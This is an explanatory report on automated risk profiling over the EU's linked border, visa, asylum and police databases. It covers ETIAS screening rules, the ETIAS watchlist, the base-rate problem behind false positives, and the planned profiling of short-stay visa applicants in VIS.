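# Automated risk profiling over shared cross-border government databases

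## How governments connect their databases and flag people as risks

Automated risk profiling over shared government databases means using computers to check people against records that several countries share and to select some of those people for closer attention. An official sees a "hit" when a person's data automatically matches a record, a watchlist entry or a description of a type of person the authorities consider risky. The consequences range from a few extra questions at a passport desk to a refused visa or an arrest.

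Many of these systems are in the European Union, partly because 29 European countries, known as the Schengen area, have given up routine checks at the borders between them. Once Greek border guards let a visitor in, that person can usually travel on to Norway without showing a passport again, so Norway has an interest in what information the Greek guards can see.

### Why the EU linked its databases

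EU institutions had talked about linking their police, border and asylum databases since the early 2000s, but concrete plans date from 2016. In *Frontex and interoperable databases*, a briefing for the civil liberties group Statewatch, Jones, Lanneau and Maccanico (2023) trace the change to how the European Commission, the EU's executive, presented a series of terrorist attacks and the arrival of more than one million refugees as security threats. The Commission promised to close "information gaps" and "blind spots" by connecting existing databases and building new ones.

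Jones and colleagues openly criticize the project, mainly because officials looking for gaps can always name another one. Later developments give them some support. Eurodac, which began as a register of asylum seekers' fingerprints, now covers several other groups of migrants, and eu-LISA, the EU agency that builds and runs the large shared databases, is working on further connections for police biometrics and airline passenger data. The Commission's practical complaint was also reasonable. With separate systems, a person could register under one name as a visa applicant and under another as an asylum seeker, and no official would see both entries without searching both systems.

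The resulting legal and technical framework for searching and linking the EU's border, visa, asylum and police databases is called interoperability. It rests on two regulations of 20 May 2019: Regulation 2019/817 covers borders and visas, and Regulation 2019/818 covers police and judicial cooperation, asylum and migration. Both entered into force on 11 June 2019 (European Commission, 2025). The EU needed two regulations because slightly different groups of countries take part in its border rules and in its police and asylum rules. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1156* (2026), which set the start date for one of the linking tools, does not bind Ireland, an EU member. Yet it is part of the Schengen law that Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Liechtenstein, which are not EU members, have agreed to develop with the EU.

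Nearly all of this concerns third-country nationals, meaning people who are not citizens of an EU member state.

### The six databases

The regulations link six systems. Four are in use and two are still to come.

- The Schengen Information System (SIS) dates from 1995. It holds alerts on wanted and missing people, on lost or stolen objects, and on third-country nationals whom a country has refused entry or ordered to leave. An alert can concern an EU citizen as well as a foreigner.
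- The Visa Information System (VIS) has held applications for short-stay Schengen visas since 2011. An upgrade now under way will add long-stay visas and residence permits.
- Eurodac holds the fingerprints of asylum applicants and irregular migrants aged six and over, and since June 2026 it also takes face images, identity details and travel documents.
- The Entry/Exit System (EES) records when and where short-stay visitors from outside the EU enter and leave the Schengen area, with their face images and fingerprints. It works out how long each visitor may remain and alerts national authorities to those who stay too long. It started in October 2025, and every Schengen country had it in place by 10 April 2026, as announced in eu-LISA's *Entry/Exit System fully deployed across the EU* (2026).
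- The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will hold applications for an online travel permit, at a fee of €20, from visitors who need no visa, such as British, American and Japanese citizens.
- The European Criminal Records Information System for third-country nationals (ECRIS-TCN) will be an index of non-EU nationals and stateless people whom courts in the EU have convicted. It will point an authority to the member state that has the criminal record, and the record itself will stay there.

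Official timetables for ETIAS and ECRIS-TCN have been unreliable. eu-LISA's *Outlook*, a plan completed in February 2026, scheduled both to launch that year. By August, Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) described an indefinite delay, and in mid-October Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) reported that a launch before the end of the year was unlikely and that no date had been set. ECRIS-TCN has attracted far less press. The news items on eu-LISA's *Updates* page, which ran to 19 October 2026, include no launch of either system.

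### The five linking tools

Five shared tools run on top of the databases. To see how they work, suppose police stop a man who has no passport and doubt the name he gives.

The officer enters the man's details once in the European Search Portal (ESP), which searches several databases at the same time, including those of Interpol and of Europol, the EU's police agency. Access depends on the officer's job. eu-LISA describes user profiles that limit each official to the systems they are legally allowed to search, so a border guard and a migration officer can enter the same name and get different results. The portal keeps no copy of what it retrieves.

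If the officer also takes fingerprints or a photograph, the shared Biometric Matching Service (sBMS) converts them into numerical templates and looks for similar templates across the systems.

The information the officer most wants is probably in the Common Identity Repository (CIR), a central store with one file for each person who appears in the EES, VIS, ETIAS, Eurodac or ECRIS-TCN. SIS keeps its own records separately. A file contains a name, a date of birth, a sex and travel document details, and Jones and colleagues also list nationality, fingerprints and a face image. Before the repository existed, an officer had to guess which database might contain the man. Now one query is supposed to cover them all. The rules are tighter for an investigator who wants the data to solve a serious crime. The investigator first gets only a "hit" or "no hit" and must then request access to the original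 system. Even a hit in Eurodac reveals that the person has either applied for asylum or come to the authorities' notice as an irregular migrant.

The Multiple-Identity Detector (MID) compares identity files across systems and links those that may belong to one person using several names or to several people with similar names. An official has to resolve the doubtful links by hand.

The last of the five, the Central Repository for Reporting and Statistics (CRRS), plays no part in the check on the man. It strips names and identification numbers from the data and lets EU bodies produce figures on migration trends, visa patterns and data quality. Jones and colleagues argue that this statistical use could have further-reaching effects than individual checks while being harder to see. Frontex, the EU's border agency, bases its operations on what it calls risk analysis, and the statistics will give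 it much more material. They also point to academic work that finds gendered and racialised assumptions in Frontex's analyses. They made this prediction in 2023, before the tool had started, but their reasoning holds. Removing names protects the individuals in the data, but an analyst can still use a table of refusal or overstay rates by nationality and age to decide that young men from a certain country are a risk. Frontex will also operate the central unit of ETIAS, so the agency that studies the patterns will help apply them.

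Three of the five tools are running today. The biometric service began in May 2025, when eu-LISA brought it into use for VIS and the EES. The repository and the portal both started on 12 June 2026, the date the European Commission (2026) set for the portal in a separate decision. eu-LISA's *New Eurodac enters operation* announced the enlarged Eurodac the same day. The June launch did not include the identity detector or the statistics repository. Biometric Update's *eu-LISA positive about EES despite three countries lagging behind deployment* (2026) reported that the detector was still in development in March and that the statistics repository was expected in 2026. Work on the detector was continuing when Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability* appeared in June. eu-LISA expects the whole framework to be working by 2027.

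The single search across six databases that most descriptions of the scheme present was not yet available in mid-2026. Two of the six had not opened, and the links to three others were incomplete. In its plan for 2026, eu-LISA was still finishing the design of the connections between the linking tools and two of those three, SIS and VIS, and developing the connection to the EES. It scheduled a narrower link to all three for security checks on newly arrived irregular migrants. After the June launch, eu-LISA (2026) referred to a first phase of the new Eurodac. Interoperability takes €60.5 million of the agency's 2026 budget, about a quarter of its operational spending and roughly twice the amount set aside for the EES.

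### What lies outside: benefit data

The two 2019 regulations do not cover databases of welfare and social security claims, and none of the six linked systems is a benefits database. EU countries exchange social security data through a separate network, the Electronic Exchange of Social Security Information (EESSI). National institutions use it to send one another standard electronic documents about individual cases, for example to establish which country owes a pension or family allowance to someone who has worked in two. National authorities carry out the profiling that uses benefit data, and some have treated a claimant's nationality, residence or travel as a reason for suspicion.

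### Matching and profiling

A "hit" can come from two different operations. One is data matching, which compares a person's details with existing records to see whether that person is already listed. Matching occurs, for example, when a border guard scans a passport and the screen shows an SIS alert for a stolen document. The portal, the biometric service and the identity repository all do data matching.

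Profiling means judging a person's likely risk from traits they share with other people, without any record against that person. A trait or combination of traits used this way, such as an age range plus a nationality, is called a risk indicator. ETIAS will compare applicants with existing databases and also profile them with algorithms that EU law calls screening rules.

On an official's screen the results can look much the same. They go wrong in different ways.

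A match can be wrong because the computer has confused two people with similar names and birth dates, or because the record itself is wrong, whether from a typing error, an alert that a country should have deleted, or an entry made on poor grounds. A search can also miss someone because of a different spelling or a new passport, or because no authority has ever listed that person. Confusions between people increase with the number of records searched. If the details of two unrelated people coincide once in every million comparisons, a search of one million records produces one wrong match on average, and a search of fifty million produces fifty. Linking databases therefore produces more confusions as well as more correct matches, unless the comparison becomes stricter. Still, these are errors of fact. Fingerprints or an old passport can usually show that the person at the desk is not the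 person in the file, and the problem should go away once the authorities correct the record.

A profile may flag a person whose records contain no errors to correct. For example, she may be twenty-six and unmarried, and many earlier visitors from her city may have overstayed. The flag is based on what those visitors did. She can offer evidence about herself, such as a job or a return ticket, but she will still be from the same city the next time she applies. Mistaken identity affects people more or less one at a time, though people with common names are affected more often, whereas a profile affects everyone with the trait it looks for. If nationality is one of the traits, the wrong flags will be concentrated among people of that nationality.

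Still, there is a serious argument for profiling, because matching finds only people whom some authority has already noticed. Someone preparing a first offence, or travelling for a smuggling network with a clean passport, has no record to match, so a government that wants to stop that person before the journey has little to use except patterns. Whether patterns are good enough is largely an empirical question, and governments seldom publish the numbers needed to answer it.

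A match is only as useful as the record behind it, and some records are themselves suspicions. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bolsters Schengen database with real-time alerts on terrorist suspects* (2026), SIS has since 15 October 2026 accepted a new type of alert, based on information from trusted countries and organisations outside the EU, that can cover people who are only suspected of terrorist activity. A border guard who gets a hit on such an alert may have identified the person correctly but still know very little about whether the suspicion is sound.

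### Why rare risks produce mostly wrong flags

Describing how often flags are wrong requires three terms. A false positive is a flagged person who does not pose the risk or is not the person in the record. The base rate is the share of all people checked who pose the risk. Precision is the share of flagged people who are not false positives.

A hypothetical system checks 10 million applicants, of whom 1,000 pose the risk it screens for, a base rate of 0.01%. It detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. This produces 900 correct flags and about 50,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of flagged applicants pose the risk. An official who sees a flag might still suppose that the applicant is probably dangerous, because most people would consider a system with these error rates very good.

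The system flags 900 of the 1,000 applicants who pose a risk. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the 9,999,000 harmless applicants, or 49,995 people. Only 900 of the 50,895 people it flags pose a risk, a precision of about 1.8%.

In general, with b for the base rate, d for the share of real risks detected and f for the false-alarm rate:

precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. The table varies one assumption at a time and keeps the number of applicants at 10 million.

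| Assumption | Real risks | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 900 | 49,995 | 100 | 1.8% |
| Base rate ten times higher | 10,000 | 9,000 | 49,950 | 1,000 | 15.3% |
| False-alarm rate ten times lower | 1,000 | 900 | about 5,000 | 100 | 15.3% |
| Every real risk detected | 1,000 | 1,000 | 49,995 | 0 | 2.0% |

With ten times as many real risks, the number of right flags rises tenfold while the number of wrong ones barely changes, so precision rises from 1.8% to 15.3% even though the software is no better. More than five flags in six are still wrong. The last row shows that a system that never misses a real risk is scarcely more precise than one that misses a tenth of them, because almost all the errors are false alarms among the very large number of harmless people. For half of the flags to be right in the starting case,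 the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless applicant in 11,000.

Accuracy is a poor standard for such systems. The hypothetical system above classifies 99.5% of applicants correctly, but one that flagged nobody would classify 99.99% correctly.

In profiling, the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless people who have the trait being flagged. Suppose that 1,000 of 10 million applicants pose a real risk, and that a certain combination of age and nationality fits 40% of them and 2% of the harmless applicants. People with that combination are then about twenty times likelier than the average applicant to pose the risk, so the indicator is predictive. Yet a rule based on it would flag 400 real risks and 199,980 harmless people, and about 499 out of every 500 flags would be wrong. Much of the disagreement about profiling arises because defenders cite the twentyfold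 difference in risk while critics cite the share of wrong flags, and both figures are correct.

The usual response to false positives is manual review, in which an official checks each hit before anyone acts on it. Review can help a great deal, but wrong flags can still outnumber right ones. If reviewers in the starting case confirmed every real risk and wrongly confirmed 5% of the false positives, they would uphold about 2,500 wrong flags alongside the 900 right ones.

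Real systems are harder to assess than the invented one because the authorities don't know the true number of risks. Where exit records are good, a government can in principle count how many of the visitors it flagged but admitted went on to overstay. It can't do the same for the people it turned away, because they never had the chance to go home on time. A refusal can therefore look like a success whether or not the flag was right.

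## Screening visa-free visitors before they travel to Europe

Citizens of more than 60 countries can visit the Schengen area for up to 90 days in any 180 without a visa. Under ETIAS, they will have to apply online for permission first, and the system will assess them partly by what other travellers with similar traits have done. According to Germany's federal data protection authority, BfDI (2024), the requirement covers about 1.4 billion people. Only a small share of them will travel in any one year, but a rule that flags one applicant in fifty would still flag many people.

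An authorisation will last three years, or until the holder's passport expires, if sooner. According to the *ETIAS Info Pack* (2023), a guide from the European tourism association ETOA, air, sea and coach companies will have to check that passengers have one before they board. None of this has started because the launch is on hold.

### From the form to the decision

Suppose Marta, a 26-year-old waitress from a visa-free country, wants to spend two weeks in Spain. On the ETIAS form she gives her name, date of birth, nationality, address and passport details. She selects her level of education (none, primary, secondary or higher) and her occupation from a list of job groups that the European Commission drew up in 2021. She also has to declare any criminal convictions, any travel to a war or conflict zone, and any past decision ordering her to leave a country. ETIAS takes no fingerprints or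 photograph, but it records her IP address, which can show roughly where she applied from. Karaiskou and Vavoula call the procedure a "light" visa process in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a legal study of how people can contest algorithm-assisted decisions.

The system then searches for records about Marta in the EU's border, visa, asylum and police databases, in data held by Europol, and in two Interpol databases, one of lost or stolen travel documents and one of documents linked to police notices. It also searches the ETIAS watchlist, a new list of suspects. Separately, it compares her answers with the screening rules.

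If nothing matches, the system issues the authorisation automatically, without an official reading the form. Under the upgraded visa system, national officials will still examine every visa application.

A hit sends the application to the ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex, where an official checks whether the hit is correct. This can clear up a mistaken database match, but there is much less to check when the hit comes from a screening rule. If a rule flags restaurant workers in their twenties of a certain nationality from a certain city, any hit is correct unless the applicant filled in the form incorrectly.

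The Central Unit forwards confirmed hits to an ETIAS National Unit, an office in one of the participating countries that decides the application. If the hit came from a country's data, the case normally goes to that country, or to the country with the most recent data if several supplied it. The national unit must refuse an applicant who matches certain SIS alerts, such as one for a stolen passport or a ban on entry. In other cases, an official weighs the risk. The official can ask Marta for more documents and, in exceptional cases, call her to an interview. If she misses the deadline or the interview, the unit can refuse her for that reason alone.

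Travellers who are refused will receive a standard form by email and can appeal in the country that refused them. Border guards still decide whether to admit those who are approved, and an authorisation can carry a flag that allows guards to take the traveller aside for a closer check.

### The watchlist

Europol and the member states will fill the watchlist with people they suspect of terrorism or another serious crime, or have reason to believe will commit one. The rules are in the chapter of the ETIAS Regulation, the 2018 law that created the system, headed *The ETIAS Screening Rules and the ETIAS Watchlist*. An entry needs only one item of data, which can be a phone number, an email address or an IP address with no name attached. People who apply over the same hotel or university network may share an IP address, so an entry with only an IP address could flag people who have never met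 the suspect.

Before adding an entry to the watchlist, Europol or the member state must judge whether the information is accurate and important enough, and must estimate how the entry would affect the share of applications that officials have to process by hand. eu-LISA has to build a tool for that estimate, but it will measure workload, not accuracy, and an entry that flags only three people may be wrong about all three. The authority must also check SIS. If the information is good enough for an SIS alert, the authority should put it there instead, so the watchlist will probably collect cases where the evidence is too weak or fragmentary for an alert.

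Europol and the member states must review their entries at least once a year. They must withdraw an entry if its data are out of date or if the original reasons for it are proven to no longer hold. This is hard to prove when the reason was a belief about what somebody will do in the future.

Karaiskou and Vavoula have similar worries about outside data. Some governments have abused Interpol notices to pursue political opponents abroad, and Europol has in the past used information that it had rated as unconfirmed. An exiled journalist with a visa-free passport could therefore trigger a hit because a hostile government wants to find him. A national unit that understood this could still approve him, since only certain SIS alerts require it to refuse.

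### How the Central Unit will make a screening rule

Under Article 33 of the Regulation, the Commission defines the risks and the Central Unit writes the rules. ETIAS screens for threats to security, illegal immigration and epidemics. The Commission has to define these risks from the following evidence:

- EES statistics that show abnormal rates of overstaying, or of refusals at the border, for a specific group of travellers;
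- ETIAS statistics that show abnormal rates of refused authorisations for a specific group;
- correlations between answers on the application form and later overstaying or refusals at the border;
- factual information from member states about security threats, or about overstaying and refusals of entry in their own countries;
- information about disease outbreaks from member states, the EU's disease control agency and the World Health Organization.

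The article contains no figure for what counts as "abnormal".

In a further decision, the Commission specifies the risks on which the Central Unit may base rules. It must review these risks at least every six months and issue a new decision where necessary. The Commission adopted decisions of both kinds on 23 November 2021, almost four years before the EES recorded its first traveller, so it cannot have used EES or ETIAS statistics in making them.

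The Central Unit then turns each specific risk into risk indicators. It may build them from age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and job group. For example, if the Commission had identified overstaying by young restaurant workers from one country, the indicator might combine an age range of 18 to 30 with that nationality and the job group that covers waiters. The Central Unit must consult the ETIAS Screening Board before it adopts, changes or deletes an indicator, and must assess each one before and after use. The six-month deadline applies only to the Commission's risks, and Article 33 sets no timetable for reviewing the indicators.

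The indicators must be "targeted and proportionate". The Central Unit may not base them solely on sex or age, and it may not use information that reveals race, ethnic or social origin, language, religion, political opinions, disability or sexual orientation, among other things. The Regulation does not ban indicators based solely on nationality outright, but they would still have to be proportionate.

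It is also hard to see how the Central Unit can use the permitted traits without indirectly using the forbidden ones. Karaiskou and Vavoula point out that nationality can reveal someone's social origin when combined with age, sex, city and occupation. Where a minority lives mostly in one city, the city alone may indicate a person's ethnicity.

ETIAS has to assess whether applicants pose a high epidemic risk, but applicants do not declare anything about their health. In practice, this means drawing conclusions from facts such as where they live. *The Processing of Health-Related Data* (2025), a post on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog, criticizes the lack of specific safeguards for people whose health the system assesses in this way.

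### Where the statistics will come from

Many of the statistics used to set the rules will come from the Central Repository for Reporting and Statistics, which pools data from the shared databases after removing names. Karaiskou and Vavoula cite a non-public eu-LISA report from 2022 on the use of AI tools with this repository. The tools could search past data on overstayers and people refused entry for shared characteristics, then suggest risky groups that nobody had thought to look at. The software would find correlations without explaining why a group overstays more often, and a rule based on them would rely on the group behaving as it did before.

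At first the repository will hold little data on most of the permitted traits. The EES records a visitor's age, sex and nationality, but not their job, schooling or home city, which the EU will learn only when people start filling in ETIAS forms. Even then, nobody can tell how those answers relate to overstaying until the applicants have travelled and either left on time or stayed too long. The earliest rules based on shared statistics will therefore probably depend heavily on nationality, because the Central Unit is not allowed to rely on sex or age alone.

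The overstay figures may be unreliable for a while. A grace period for introducing the EES ended on 6 September 2026, but nine member states may still delay full checks (Corry, 2026, *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time*). The EES treats visitors as overstayers when their permitted time has run out and it has no record of their exit. If a busy airport lets departing passengers through without registering them, some people who went home on time will look like overstayers. These errors will affect some nationalities more than others, because travellers of a given nationality tend to use the same few airports. A group could have an abnormal overstay rate because its flights leave from a terminal with broken equipment.

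### What an accurate rule would catch

In a hypothetical year with perfect statistics, ten million people apply and 1% of them, or 100,000, would overstay. The Central Unit writes a rule for a group of 200,000 applicants, of whom 4% would overstay, four times the average rate.

The rule flags 8,000 people who would overstay and 192,000 who would go home on time, so 96% of the flags are wrong. It misses the other 92,000 overstayers, who do not fit the description and will get automatic approval if no database record matches them.

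Officials review flagged applications before deciding whether to refuse them, and they may be good at it. Suppose a rule flags 200,000 people, of whom 8,000 would overstay, and officials refuse half of those 8,000 and only 5% of the others. They would turn away 4,000 people who would have overstayed and 9,600 who would have gone home on time, so about 71% of the refusals would be wrong. The review would still be useful, because 29% of refusals would be right, compared with 4% of flags, and officials would approve 182,400 people who would have gone home on time. At twenty minutes a file, reviewing this one rule's flags would occupy about 40 officials full time for a year.

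### How refusals become evidence for the next rule

The Commission may use the rate at which ETIAS refuses a group as one of its sources, but that rate depends partly on the screening rules. Suppose conditions in the flagged group's home country improve the following year, and its true overstay rate falls to 1%, the same as everyone else's. The rule stays in place, and officials make the same proportion of mistakes.

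| Flagged group of 200,000 | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Would overstay | 8,000 (4%) | 2,000 (1%) |
| Rightly refused | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly refused | 9,600 | 9,900 |
| Refusal rate | 6.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 71% | 91% |
| Overstay rate among those approved | 2.1% | 0.5% |

The flagged group now poses no more risk than any other, but officials still refuse 5.5% of its applicants. Applicants whom no rule covers can be refused only if they match a database record. If officials refuse 0.5% of them, the flagged group's refusal rate is more than ten times theirs, and the Commission could accurately call it abnormal. The rule would then have produced the refusal rate that justifies keeping it. Karaiskou and Vavoula warn of a "vicious circle of self-fulfilling prophecies", mainly because officials already bring ethnic and social stereotypes to immigration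 decisions.

Border checks could have the same effect. If people in the group more often have flagged authorisations, guards will question them more often on arrival and find more reasons to turn some back. Those refusals go into the EES statistics, which the Commission also uses.

The overstay figures in the table's last row have the opposite effect. In the second year, approved members of the group overstay at half the average rate, which would give an analyst who looked only at overstaying a reason to drop the rule. Defenders of the rule could reply that the rate is low only because officials refuse the people likely to overstay. This is partly true in the first year, when 4,000 people who would have overstayed did not travel. Data on approved travellers alone are therefore not enough to settle the argument.

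A small experiment could estimate how often flagged applicants would overstay. If the EU approved 2,000 flagged applicants chosen at random, about 80 would overstay if the group's true rate were 4%, and about 20 if it were 1%, a large enough difference to tell the two rates apart. The experiment would need a change in the law, because national units must assess every hit individually. It would also be politically awkward if one of the 2,000 committed a crime. Without the experiment, the Commission could leave ETIAS refusals out of the evidence for its screening rules on illegal immigration and rely on records of overstaying, which at least reflect something that travellers did.

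### Advice from supervisors

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, commented on the risk indicators in June 2021, five months before the Commission adopted its definitions. It wanted the indicators to minimise "the number of innocent people wrongly identified by the system". This is a better target than a group's relative risk because it focuses on the 192,000 harmless people in the example rather than the fourfold difference. But it doesn't set how many wrong flags are acceptable for each overstayer found, and without such a limit the Central Unit can describe almost any rule as the minimum needed for its purpose.

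A separate body, the ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board, follows the screening rules more closely. It dates from 14 November 2022, according to *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board holds elections* (2024), a notice from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). Frontex's *ETIAS/EES* lists five seats, one each for the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), FRA, the European Data Protection Board (which brings together national data protection authorities), Frontex's own Fundamental Rights Officer and a forum that advises Frontex on fundamental rights. The forum's current representative works for the Council of Europe.

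Discrimination has been a main concern of the ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board from the start. In 2023, its first full year, the Board mostly built up its own capacity and helped with early work on the screening rules and the watchlist. FRA presented a project to it on the risk of discrimination in the screening algorithm, according to eucrim's *First Report of ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board Available*. The Board's first guidance note, listed in Frontex's public register of documents, is titled *The risk for discrimination in the context of the ETIAS screening rules*. The Board again stressed the right to non-discrimination in connection with the rules at meetings in Lisbon in June 2024, according to FRA's *Establishing the European Travel Information and Authorisation System*.

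The Board later discussed testing. FRA's short notice *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board meets* describes a June 2025 meeting on the method for making the rules and the criteria for assessing indicators before use. In April 2026 FRA reported, in another short notice, a further discussion about evaluating the rules both before and after use. The notices give the subjects of the meetings but very little of the Board's advice.

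Software that searches many groups of travellers for high overstay rates will find false patterns. Suppose it sorts 10 million applicants by 60 nationalities, two sexes, five age ranges, four levels of education and 20 job groups. This makes 48,000 groups, with about 208 people in each if they are of equal size. Even if every applicant had the same 1% risk of overstaying, around 14 groups would show an overstay rate above 4% by chance, and software looking for the riskiest groups would pick those. Testing a proposed rule on a different year's travellers would expose most of these false patterns, because a rate that was high by chance will usually fall back towards 1%. Testing it on the original data would not expose them, because the same groups would still show high rates.

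In November 2025 the EDPS announced a Board guidance note on the right to challenge a refusal in court. According to Riehle's *Protecting Applicants' Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch* (2025), the note covers clear reasons for decisions, access to the file, and openness when a decision relies on sensitive data or profiling. National authorities and EU agencies were still examining the note in December 2025.

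None of this advice is binding. The Guidance Board makes recommendations to the Screening Board, which the Central Unit must consult but need not follow. An objection about discrimination therefore passes through two bodies before it reaches the people who write the rules, and the Guidance Board cannot stop a rule it considers discriminatory. Its membership does give it access to people with stronger powers. Frontex is legally responsible for its own processing of ETIAS data, and the EDPS must investigate complaints against Frontex.

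### The case for ETIAS and its critics

EU institutions defend ETIAS mainly on grounds of timing. Border guards now have to judge a visa-free visitor's risk on arrival, often with a queue waiting. ETOA's guide presents ETIAS as a way to assess that risk in advance, which should protect internal security and speed up the border for everyone else. Airlines and shipping companies already pass on passenger data before arrival, but visitors who drive or walk across a land border generate no advance information. Derave, Genicot and Hetmanska (2022) acknowledge this in *The Risks of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which is otherwise critical of the system. Travellers benefit too, because being refused at home costs less than being refused at an airport after paying for a flight and a hotel.

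The main defence of this profiling is that a computer can approve an applicant but cannot refuse one. Under Article 26 of the Regulation, a national unit may "in no circumstances" decide automatically on the basis of a risk indicator, and it must assess the risk individually in every case. A written rule is also easier to check than a border guard's intuition. Supervisors can examine the rule and count whom it flags, whereas a guard may already be stopping young men of a certain nationality without admitting it.

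Derave and colleagues call the ETIAS algorithm "an instrument of differential exclusion" that may well harm certain groups of foreign travellers. They argue that such systematic risk assessment is part of the EU's policy of promoting "trustworthy" AI, not an exception to it. Karaiskou and Vavoula object that profiling moves the assessment from what a person has done to who the person is. They add that the EU's Court of Justice has recognised a high margin of error in comparable profiling of airline passengers.

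Their most important argument is that national units must carry out an individual assessment, but the law does not oblige them to include facts about the applicant or to apply any standard criteria. Marta's form gives the official almost no information beyond the traits that triggered the hit. An official who asks for her work contract and return ticket can make a judgement about her. Otherwise, the assessment is individual only in that it concerns one file, and the official may simply agree with the computer.

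Applicants are also unlikely to know what they need to disprove. Karaiskou and Vavoula expect the authorities to keep the rules secret so that travellers cannot adapt their answers, and they note that the information the authorities must publish about ETIAS does not have to mention profiling. A refusal can give "illegal immigration risk" as the ground. Officials must add facts and reasons in a text box, which is an improvement on the equivalent visa form, but no rule requires them to mention that a profile was involved. Karaiskou and Vavoula would require a plain-language explanation of why the hit occurred, even if the exact indicators stayed secret. For database hits, they support an EDPS recommendation that the refusal at least name the database.

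The argument for secrecy has some force for security rules, since a terrorist who knew that a certain occupation triggered a check would choose a different one on the form. It is weaker for rules about overstaying, because most of the permitted traits are hard to change and lying about them is risky when an official may ask for proof. The EU could also publish how many people each rule flags, and what share of them officials then refuse, without revealing the indicators.

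### A launch without a date

In 2022 the EU planned to open ETIAS in May 2023, and in late 2025 the target was autumn 2026. The EU postponed the launch on 11 August 2026 after technical failures and long queues at the EES. Corry (2026) reports in *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely* that eu-LISA needed more time to repair the connections between systems, and that the authorities wanted the fingerprint and photograph checks at the border to run smoothly before they added another requirement. eu-LISA's management board planned to discuss a new timetable in September.

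ETIAS still had no launch date in mid-October. Corry (2026) reports in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* that by then Frontex and the travel industry had found more than 150 fraudulent or misleading websites, some with countdown timers or offers of limited places. Anyone who believes they have already bought an ETIAS does not have a valid one.

The screening system has not launched, so there are no error figures from live use. The EU could still estimate errors before launch. The EES already records who overstays, with their age, sex and nationality, so the Central Unit could run any proposed rule that uses only those traits on past travellers and count how many people it would have wrongly flagged. Nobody would lose a trip because of the test. Its results would only be as reliable as the exit records, which is another reason to get the EES working properly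 first.

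## Risk scores for visa applicants

ETIAS has not screened anyone yet, but some governments have been scoring visa applicants since about 2015. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom both used nationality in their scores, and both said the scores only sorted files and that officials made the decisions. The EU is now building profiling into the Visa Information System (VIS), which Schengen consulates share, so the same defence will soon apply to far more applicants.

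Visa applicants generally come from poorer countries than ETIAS applicants. In a Statewatch study of how the EU screens travellers, Jones (2020) counted about five billion citizens of 105 countries who need a visa for a short visit. Schengen consulates received about 11.7 million applications in 2024 and refused roughly one in seven.

### What the upgraded system will check

Suppose Kofi, a 31-year-old electrician from Ghana, wants to attend his sister's wedding in Rotterdam. He fills in a form and gives the Dutch consulate ten fingerprints, a photograph and proof of medical insurance. The consulate can also ask for bank statements, travel tickets or proof of a job, and can interview him. An official who reads all this knows much more about Kofi than an ETIAS official will know about Marta.

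The consulate then opens a file on him in VIS. Officials can already link it to his earlier applications and to those of his relatives. According to *Roadmap for interoperability* (2026), a blog article on the EU's police and border databases, opening a file in the upgraded system will also start an automatic search of the EES, ETIAS, SIS, Eurodac, ECRIS-TCN, VIS and Europol's data. If something matches, the country handling the application reviews the match by hand and decides whether to grant the visa.

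A European Commission (2024) presentation summed up the purpose of these searches in a question: "Do any negative indicators exist in the EU information systems"? It is reasonable for a consulate to ask this, but many of the matching records will be ambiguous. If Kofi applied for asylum in Italy at 25, was refused and went home voluntarily, Eurodac may return a correct hit. One official could read it as a sign that he will try to stay again, and another as evidence that he obeys decisions. Manual review can confirm that the fingerprints are his, but not which official is right.

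The same databases could also help him once the EES has recorded that he left on time after each of a few visits. According to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts visa strategy and new recommendation on attracting talent for innovation* (2026), the Commission's visa strategy promises longer-lasting visas for "trusted travellers". First-time applicants have no such history.

### Profiles for short-stay visas

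The searches will cover long-stay visas and residence permits as well as short visits, but Karaiskou and Vavoula note that the profiling applies only to applicants for short-stay Schengen visas like Kofi's.

The legal basis is a 2021 law that revised the VIS rules. Under its Article 9j, the ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex will write the risk indicators based on risks that the Commission defines, much as it does for the ETIAS screening rules, though the permitted traits differ slightly.

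| | ETIAS | Revised VIS, short-stay visas |
|---|---|---|
| Traits in both | Age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, job group | The same |
| Traits in only one | Level of education | Purpose of travel, country of destination, country of first entry |
| Fingerprints and photograph | No | Yes |
| If nothing matches | Automatic approval | An official still examines the application |
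| If a profile matches | An official examines the application | An official examines it knowing about the match |

Purpose and destination make the profiles more specific. The Central Unit could write an indicator that covers young men from one country who say they are visiting family in the Netherlands, but not tourists from the same country. This would probably reduce the number of people it wrongly flags. However, people who visit family in Rotterdam mostly have relatives who emigrated there, so the purpose of a trip, combined with nationality and destination, can point to a particular ethnic community. Permitted traits could therefore stand in for forbidden ones, as in ETIAS.

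The Central Unit will also start with much more evidence for visa profiles than for ETIAS profiles. VIS already holds years of applications and decisions, and, as with ETIAS, the Commission may use abnormal refusal rates to define risks. Consulates refuse many applications because they doubt that the applicant will go home. If consular officials have been too suspicious of a group for years, its recorded refusal rate will be abnormal before the first profile exists.

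The last two rows of the table matter most for the argument that a score only sorts files. In ETIAS, an applicant with no hits cannot be refused, so the profile makes a refusal possible for someone with a clean record. A consulate can refuse Kofi without a profile, because under the EU's visa rules reasonable doubt about his intention to leave is enough. The profile therefore changes less for a visa applicant, but its effect is harder to see, because nobody can tell from a refusal whether the official would have had the same doubt without it.

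### A start date that keeps moving

Under the current plan, all member states will gradually bring the revised VIS into operation by the first quarter of 2030, according to *Roadmap for interoperability*.

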